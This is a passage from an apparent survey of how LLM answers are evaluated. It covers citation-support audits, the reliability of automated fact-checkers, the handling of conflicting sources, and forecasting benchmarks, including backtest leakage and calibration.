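Each step involves choices that affect the result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) stated their choices for 1,913 claims from language-model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They approved a list of web domains in advance and dated each label, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. They also marked whether each claim directly answered the question. For example, the claim that there is normally a fee directly answers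 "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", and the evidence refutes it. Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim.

A checker that uses sources the answer did not cite can find good support for a claim and wrongly conclude that the cited source supports it. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, prevent this by requiring separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does.

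Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turn such judgments into scores. They record which sources each statement cites and which sources actually support it, and then calculate:

Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

Unsupported share = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

A statement that cites the wrong item on its own source list lowers citation accuracy but does not count as unsupported.

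### Audits of citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats as separate questions whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. Existence is the easiest to check, but some systems do badly even on that. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines had fully correct details. The study did not check whether the sources supported the claims, so the share of usable citations could be even lower.

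Systems that search the web usually link to real and relevant pages, but those pages often do not support the stated facts. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined cited reports from 14 models. Every link in GPT-5.4's reports worked and 93.7% led to relevant content, but the source supported the stated facts in 47.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%.

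These figures may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also counted uncertain cases as failures.

*DeepTRACE* tested public systems in August 2025 and found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches many sources before writing a report, were unsupported, compared with 97.5% from Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with that system's citation accuracy of 58%, since a citation is accurate only if the source supports the statement.

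Citations often fail because the paper supports only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. Models may also exaggerate how closely a source matches a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match.

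In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied partial support in a setting close to the clinic's. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and had to back each claim with an exact quotation. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of all claims that passed each check.

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation gives at least partial support | Quotation gives full support | Full support after a search for better quotations |
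|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately, but its quotations were often too short to support the whole claim. The last column shows that the guideline sections it had read usually contained the missing support. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that its claims were false, but the incomplete quotations are still a problem for a doctor who wants to verify those claims quickly.

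Audits also differ in whether they count statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported, while about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. If each statement in a ten-statement answer independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that the whole answer is fully supported is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

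None of these audits tests whether a source is adequate for a particular decision. A trial in healthy adults can fully support a claim about five-day courses and still be a poor basis for treating patients with weakened immune systems.

### How reliable are the checkers?

Most of the audits rely on a language model to judge whether citations support the claims, and the choice of model can change the measured rate of unsupported citations severalfold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same scientific answers. The share of citations they called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. When three of the checkers judged the same 300 sentences, one checker accepted 60–80% of the citations that another flagged.

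Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 claims that people had labelled. The most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims, but also 46% of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted only 3% of the unsupported claims, but rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. *EAVer* (2026) calls the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts the false support rate. A clinic would probably care more about this rate than about overall accuracy, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to read through and a missed error could affect a prescription.

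Stronger models do not remove the difficulty. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight language models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support, too close for the test to distinguish the models. The test was deliberately hard, and only 18.4% of its citations supported their claims.

Checkers also do worse in conditions closer to real use. Niwa and colleagues tested six models, whose F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they were given the decisive passage. When the models had to find the evidence in up to ten pages, the scores fell to between 0.46 and 0.71, though the two commercial models' scores fell much less than those of most of the small open models. Seeing the whole answer could also mislead a checker. One open model labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the passage, and 93%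 when also given the question and the full answer. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically reliable for only three.

The human labels used to test checkers also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 fact-checking items and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. People disagree especially often about difficult items. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), annotators gave the same label to 72% of 40 sampled cases.

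Some developers try to design systems whose answers are easier to check. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that links each claim to the calculation or earlier claims behind it. An auditor can then trace a conclusion back to the raw data to find a faulty step. But the automatic check confirms only that the calculated value exists, so a misleading description of a correct number would still pass.

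Checking an answer claim by claim also cannot show that nothing is missing, as Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders*. If the clinic's answer accurately reports the trial's relapse rates but omits that the trial excluded people with weakened immune systems, every claim passes. To notice the omission, the manager needs a pharmacist who knows the trial, or a list of what a complete answer should contain.

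## Handling conflicting information

An answer can pass a claim-by-claim check that requires only one supporting document, even if another document contradicts it. At the clinic, the claim that five days are enough would pass such a check because the trial supports it, even though the guideline does not.

### Memory, documents and numbers

A document can conflict with what the model learned in training, with another document or with a set of numbers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a clash between the prompt and the model's training a "context-memory conflict" and a clash between two parts of the prompt an "inter-context conflict". A document conflicts with numbers when, for example, a nurse's note calls a patient stable but the temperature chart shows a steady rise.

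In the gene experiments, agents often kept an answer from memory when the data contradicted it, which lowered their evidence-grounded accuracy. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also rely too heavily on the documents they are given. The researchers took 203 questions about medical treatments, each with the trials needed to answer it, and replaced the treatment throughout both with a made-up word, a different medicine, an ordinary object or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The nine models tested mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. Even under a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points when the trials were altered. *MedMeta* (2026) also reports that every model it tested failed to reject factually incorrect evidence. A model therefore can't handle such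 conflicts well by always relying on the document or always relying on its memory.

### Why the sources disagree

When two documents conflict, the right response depends on why they conflict. The table adapts categories from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) to clinical settings.

| Cause | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Real disagreement | Two sound trials reach different results | Describe both results neutrally |
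| Outdated source | An old web page gives a dose that has since changed | Give the current dose |
| Unreliable source | A blog misreports the trial's relapse rate | Ignore the blog |
| Ambiguous question | "What is the dose?", when adults and children need different doses | Give both doses and say whom each is for |

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries, with about nine web pages each, and had experts label the cause of any conflict. For questions with a single correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode included that answer 90.8% of the time. But when the sources really disagreed, only 36.2% of its replies handled the disagreement properly. In the failures the researchers examined, the model gave only one view or heavily favoured one. Telling the model the cause of the conflict raised the share of replies that handled it properly to 87.9%.

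The 36.2% figure may be too low. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, using most of the same queries with the model's reasoning mode off. Their judge approved 82.4% of the replies to questions with real disagreement. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers set the judge up. In both studies, telling the model the true cause of the conflict helped.

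Outside a test, the model has to identify the cause of a conflict itself. Khatri and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash named the cause correctly for 70.0% of queries. They also took 96 queries whose sources agreed and, for each, rewrote one page to state a wrong answer. The model labelled only 52.1% of these cases as misinformation. Giving the answering model a predicted cause instead of the true one improved its replies according to one judge but not another.

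Without such help, models often don't mention a conflict at all. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models searched texts of about 1,000 words containing two conflicting answers and almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but when the researchers removed that instruction from some of the tests, the models still didn't report most conflicts.

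Language models also have difficulty choosing the correct answer when information conflicts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that GPT-5 chose correctly in 68.0% of conflicts caused by changes over time and 61.5% of those caused by misinformation.

### Three studies and a one-word key

Suppose a benchmark asks whether adding a steroid to the antibiotic speeds recovery from a chest infection, and supplies three studies:

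- A large trial gave the steroid to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. In each group, 600 recovered within a week.
- Two small studies each had 40 patients per group. In both, 32 recovered within a week with the steroid and 20 without it.

A benchmark might include the question "Does this steroid help?" and have "yes" in its answer key, perhaps because the key's author counted two studies in favor and one against. A reply of "yes" scores 1. Another reply is that two small studies found a benefit but a much larger trial found none, so the evidence does not establish that the steroid helps. This reply scores 0, although it is more accurate and more useful to a doctor.

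Counting studies is a poor way to combine them, because small studies give much less precise estimates. The usual method weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result. The large trial found a difference of 0 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, and each small study found a difference of 30 points with a standard error of about 10.1. The weighted average is

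(2 × 30/10.1²) / (1/2.2² + 2/10.1²) ≈ 2.6 points

with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 6.7. The steroid may have a small benefit or none, and "yes" hides this.

A benchmark can fix part of the problem with a better answer key. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues wrote 284 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that assesses medical evidence. The possible answers include "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The 24 models they tested did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", usually because they chose a more definite answer. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model at 62.4% overall, was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did.

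Polzak and colleagues conclude that models are not sceptical enough of weak studies. The comparison between 92% and 41% is less convincing than it looks, because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to classify whether each study agreed with the review. Misreading a study could both make it appear to disagree with the review and make the model's final answer wrong.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find evidence on a health question and write a full conclusion, but blocked access to the Cochrane review that answered it. They scored each conclusion from 0 to 1 for how well its facts matched the review's. The best agent in their main test scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The researchers read 20 agent logs closely and found that in 18 the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as overstating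 how certain a very uncertain finding was. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because two doctors judging whether individual facts were correct agreed on only 69% of the labels.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. The method has three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
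2. Compare each claim with each document separately, and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. Combine the labels. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

If s documents support a claim and c contradict it, the two versions of the score are

CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

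CS-R = the average of c / (s + c) over all claims

Lower is better for both. The rule about partial support is meant to reward qualified statements. For instance, a document recommending a vaccine and a document listing exceptions both support the claim "most people should have the vaccine, but some should not".

The table applies the method to the steroid question. The last row assumes that the labeller treats each half of the sentence as a claim about whether the steroid works.

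| Answer | Score against the key | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it speeds recovery" | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "No, it does not speed recovery" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Small studies found that it helps, but a large trial found that it does not", as one claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

ConflictScore gives the balanced sentence the best possible score when it is kept whole, but a worse CS-R than the flat "yes" when it is split. The flat "yes" also scores better than the flat "no", because the method counts every document equally and the two small studies outnumber the large trial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

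The method is good at detecting conflicts. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents, and it had a precision of 98%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.94. They examined 50 of its apparent labelling errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

Models then wrote reports on 100 contested topics. With a plain prompt, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were in conflict, and detailed instructions to acknowledge disagreement lowered this only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the same instructions raised it from 54% to 56%. These results are weak evidence that the models ignored the instructions, because even a report that carefully attributes each finding to its source is easily split into one-sided claims that conflict.

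Feedback from the method was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test for common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues told models about the conflicts the method found and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, and three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. But the feedback also led one model to abandon a correct answer because most of the retrieved pages contradicted it. The model had answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling gum are illegal.

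The checker compares each claim with each document, so an answer with 20 claims and 10 documents needs 200 comparisons, and doubling both numbers raises this to 800. Checking the 2,293 single claims took about six hours, or roughly ten seconds each, so a report with 30 claims would take about five minutes. A clinic changing a protocol could easily wait that long, but it would be too slow for a chatbot's everyday replies. Showing the checker all the documents at once is faster, but it then tends to miss contradictions.

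### Text against numbers

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, tested which cues models follow when a written summary and a series of measurements point in opposite directions. A program generated a risk level that rose or fell over 16 minutes, and the model had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. The researchers showed it the numbers together with a summary of a different series that implied the opposite answer, or the other way round. They tested seven small open models in four situations:

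- **No cue.** Both sources covered the same period. Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text.
- **Recency.** One source was newer, and the newer one was always right. The models followed this cue most consistently.
- **Reliability.** Half the numbers were missing, or a note warned that the text came from incomplete or corrupted observations. The intact source was always right, but most models followed this cue less well than recency.
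- **Origin.** An outside forecasting tool contradicted the observations and was always wrong. Many models trusted it anyway, and Qwen3 and Gemma were often right almost none of the time when the observations came before the forecast. Llama and Mistral were much less affected.

These results are good evidence that the models had systematic preferences, but the design limits what they show about good judgment. When no cue indicates which source is right, a model's accuracy reflects only its preference. A program that always ignored the forecasting tool would score perfectly in the last situation, yet real forecasts are often worth using. Eight of 16 values can show a clear trend, so relying on an incomplete series is not always a mistake. The models also had to choose "high" or "low" and could not report that the sources conflicted. Larger models might behave differently, and these models might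 behave differently with real patient records.

The order of the sources also mattered, and later evidence generally had more influence. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, instead found that the first of two documents had more influence. They gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect web page. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. The models averaged 82.4% without any pages, so the conflicting pair made almost no difference in the first order and lowered accuracy in the second. Swapping the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

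Because the direction of the effect varies, the clinic's manager can't correct for it by always putting the best source first. But the manager can ask again with the documents in the other order and treat a changed recommendation as a warning, as with reworded questions. The model's confidence is a less reliable warning. When Han and colleagues put the correct page in front of an incorrect one, four of the six models became more certain, even though the two pages contradicted each other.

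### Does reporting disagreement make answers evasive?

If developers reward models for acknowledging conflicts, they may get models that never commit to a conclusion. ConflictScore would not prevent this, because it gives "Some studies found a benefit and others did not" a perfect score whenever studies disagree, even if one side has far better evidence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this fault false balance, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists it among the reasons people gave for disliking AI answers on political topics.

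Cattan and colleagues found some evidence for this worry. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the type of conflict before answering, its share of appropriate replies rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on questions with real disagreement. On questions with no conflict, which it should simply have answered, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. The gain was much larger than the loss, but if most of a clinic's questions have no conflict, the loss would affect more answers.

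Other results suggest that models can acknowledge disagreement without becoming vague. Khatri and colleagues found that telling a model the type of conflict, whether the true type or a predicted one, did not make it less likely to include the correct answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of its three models resorted to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and that Llama stated the scientific consensus more firmly. That study tested pressure from users rather than instructions to report conflicts, so it is only indirect evidence.

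An answer can leave out a disagreement between sources that would not affect the choice. If one source puts the relapse rate at 4% and another at 5%, and the clinic would choose five days in either case, a single sentence giving the range is enough. When a conflict does affect the choice, the answer should report it and explain which source is stronger and why, not just say that "studies disagree".

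### When to give a verdict

Whether a reader needs a verdict depends on the decision as well as the evidence. Suppose one clinic has many patients with diabetes, for whom steroids can be risky, and would use the steroid only if it helped at least 10 more patients in 100 recover within a week. The whole interval from the three studies, −1.5 to 6.7, is below 10, so the model should advise against the steroid and mention the small studies briefly.

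Another clinic, with fewer patients at risk, would use the steroid if it helped at least 3 more in 100. The interval includes values above and below 3, so the doctors need a report that openly presents the three results and how precise each one is. If they have to decide today, the best estimate of 2.6 slightly favours leaving the steroid out, and the report should state how close the decision is.

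The weighted average also assumes that the three studies measured the same effect. If the small studies included only severely ill patients, the steroid might help that group and nobody else. A doctor could notice this from an open report but not from a verdict based on the average.

A model can also look for more evidence before answering. The medical system in *CLEAR* (2026) compares answers from the model's memory, a local collection of documents and a new search. It then keeps its conclusion, revises it, or searches again if the conflict remains. Looking for more evidence is worthwhile when the decision can wait and the evidence could change it.

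In the antibiotic case, the model should first check whether the guideline is older than the trial. If it is, the guideline may be out of date, and the model could recommend five days for patients like those in the trial, while stating that this departs from national guidance. If the guideline already takes the trial into account and still recommends ten days, the disagreement is real, and the doctors should see the reasons for each recommendation before they choose.

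## Forecasting benchmarks

The clinic's doctors may also need to know something they can't yet find in any document, such as whether the next national guideline will recommend five days. Forecasting benchmarks contain such questions and usually grade the models' probabilities by the Brier score, where lower is better. The best AI systems now do about as well on these tests as very skilled people. It is less clear how much someone with a decision to make can learn from such a score.

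### Comparisons with skilled forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. A program writes half of its questions, called dataset questions, from data series such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The rest, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on or predict events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

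By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

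"Statistically indistinguishable" means a test did not detect a difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A small sample can hide a real difference, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with the machines being better. It also warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

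Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but its objection is fair because ForecastBench compares AI systems with those 2024 forecasts, which may not be the best that people can make.

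Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects new human forecasts for each contest in its FutureEval series. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions (bots are automated forecasting systems). Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then combined those forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in each contest. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

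| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 95% interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better, but a gap like those in 2025 is very unlikely. The summer gap was also well within what chance would produce (p = 0.935).

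Single bots appear less evenly matched with the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team. In summer, four professionals beat every bot. A clinic would probably buy one system rather than combine ten, so the single-bot results are closer to the performance it would get.

How good a bot's result looks also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in another Metaculus contest, the Spring 2026 Cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 human entrants, but only 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Neither group may be the right comparison for the clinic's manager. If the manager would otherwise guess, a system much less accurate than the professionals could still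 improve the decision.

### How backtests give the answer away

Contests on future events take months, so researchers who want quicker results use backtesting. They ask a model about events whose outcomes are already known, as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how the answers can leak into such a test.

A question's inclusion in a benchmark can reveal its answer. For example, a test given in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by 2025. A model can deduce this from the test date without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 data set by Halawi and colleagues were about events that had resolved early in this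 way. In a 2025 data set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial to answer with knowledge of when they had resolved.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a related problem, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. In one such set, by Dai and colleagues, even weak classifiers could use shortcuts in the questions to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no ones correctly. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the data set is too specific in the same way, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

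Search engines also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize. A filter might catch a wrong date, but the order of the results is harder to correct. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if every page in such a list were authentic, the ranking would still give clues about later events.

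The third leak is through what the model learned in training. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model should have little or no information, but they intend it as a guide for users, not a guarantee for experimenters. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and place of their November meeting. Newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

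They do not claim to have proved that these flaws raised any published score, which would require measuring the effect.

### Measuring leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can fail badly. The study gave five leading models only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by up to 0.061 Brier points. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

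They also prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate the two effects. The researcher needs some outside reference, and they offer two:

- **The cutoff date.** Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of scores at that date is therefore a sign of leakage.
- **A clean control model.** This is a model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. If the tested model's advantage on older questions is larger than the control's, the difference is an estimate of the leakage. Adding it to the measured Brier score gives a corrected score.

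A small leak can do a lot of damage. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (0 or 1) and w the share of the way that leaked information moves the forecast towards the outcome. The new forecast is (1 − w)h + wy, and its squared error is

(1 − w)² × (h − y)²

For example, suppose a model with no leaked information would give an event a probability of 0.3, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.49. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the error falls to about 0.12, a 75% reduction. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on events that would have surprised the model, where real forecasting ability would be most valuable.

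Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. The two copies scored about equally on questions with no such documents. With 64 documents per question, the copy trained on the outcomes did better by 0.063 on average, and its advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

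Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, but the method could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-4.5 was just 0.02 behind the superforecasters in 2025, so leakage large enough to reverse a ranking could go undetected. A different comparison, with forecasts that related models had made in real time, found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but it had only 60 questions on one side of that date and 339 on the other.

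*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaced web search with search of a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, and let models read only what people had written before the forecast date. Searching the archive still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models. Qwen3-32B's score, for instance, fell from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit of search in earlier backtests was therefore probably not all due to leakage. But searching made forecasts worse when the archive held only speculation about an event. *HINDCAST* also kept only questions on which Reddit offered strong evidence in advance, and set the forecast date to the day before each market closed. Search would probably help less with a clinic's questions about next year.

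### Copying the crowd

A model can also score well by repeating what people have already predicted. From May 2023, for example, users of one prediction site bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasons. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that finds such a page can match the human crowd by copying its forecast. This can happen in live tests as well as in backtests.

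ForecastBench makes copying the market especially easy because it gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting that price unchanged. The figures use the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% earns 50 on this index and perfect foresight earns 100.

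| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the market price in the prompt. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, a harder standard because that price was more accurate. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Without the correction, both beat it (p = 0.004 and 0.017), and there is a case for dropping the correction because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The superforecasters' result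 depends on only 57 questions.

If a market exists, anyone can read its price for free, so a system is useful only to the extent that it improves on that price. Nearly everything the clinic wants to know has no market, so the ability to copy a price does not help. Without a market price to copy, ForecastBench's baseline models did hardly better than always answering 50%. The clinic can be a little less pessimistic than this result suggests, because these are simple models, and Metaculus's best bots nearly matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts.

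Dominus also found a problem with comparing scores over time. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench rescales the scores by the difficulty of all its market questions, and newer questions had made the set harder.

### Calibration and base rates

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A decision-maker can then take the probabilities at face value, but Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated forecast is less useful.

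A hundred cardinals are about to elect a pope from among themselves. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

| Measure (lower is better) | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster gave 100 people a 1% chance and one of them won, so the calibration is perfect. In the second forecast, one of the five front-runners won, which is 20% instead of 10%, and none of the others did, which is 0% instead of 0.5%. To calculate the calibration error, we average these gaps over all the cardinals:

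(5 × 0.10 + 95 × 0.005) / 100 ≈ 0.0098

Yet a newspaper preparing profiles of the likely winners would much prefer the second forecast, because the first doesn't help it choose whom to profile first. The second forecast does get a better Brier score, which also depends on how well a forecast separates likely events from unlikely ones.

The example makes calibration look a little worse as a measure than it is, because it uses a single election. The share of winners among the five front-runners can only be 0% or 20%, so it can never match the 10% forecast. Over many elections in which one of the five front-runners won half the time, the second forecaster would be well calibrated too. Still, calibration is easy to achieve by always giving the average rate, so a good calibration score is not enough to show that a forecast is informative.

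The Brier score has its own weakness when a test mixes common and rare events. If an event has probability b and a forecaster always says b, the expected score is b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for an event as likely as a coin toss but only 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance, so there is far less to gain on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind:

- One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the others. The average score is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125.
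- Another knows nothing special about the rare events but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. The average score is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2 ≈ 0.10.

The second forecaster has a clearly better average score. But if the rare events are floods and the forecasts cover 50 towns, the first can tell the authorities which two or three towns to evacuate, while the second can only give each town a 5% chance. A single average doesn't show this difference, so a benchmark should report scores separately for rare and common events.

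A low average score can also come mainly from the base rate, the overall share of questions whose answer is "yes". In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, without any news or prices. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Always answering with the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models improved on that by only 0.024 to 0.033. Even this improvement may be overstated, because the study counted questions as new if they resolved from the end of June 2025, and the cutoffs it lists for three of the four models are later than that.

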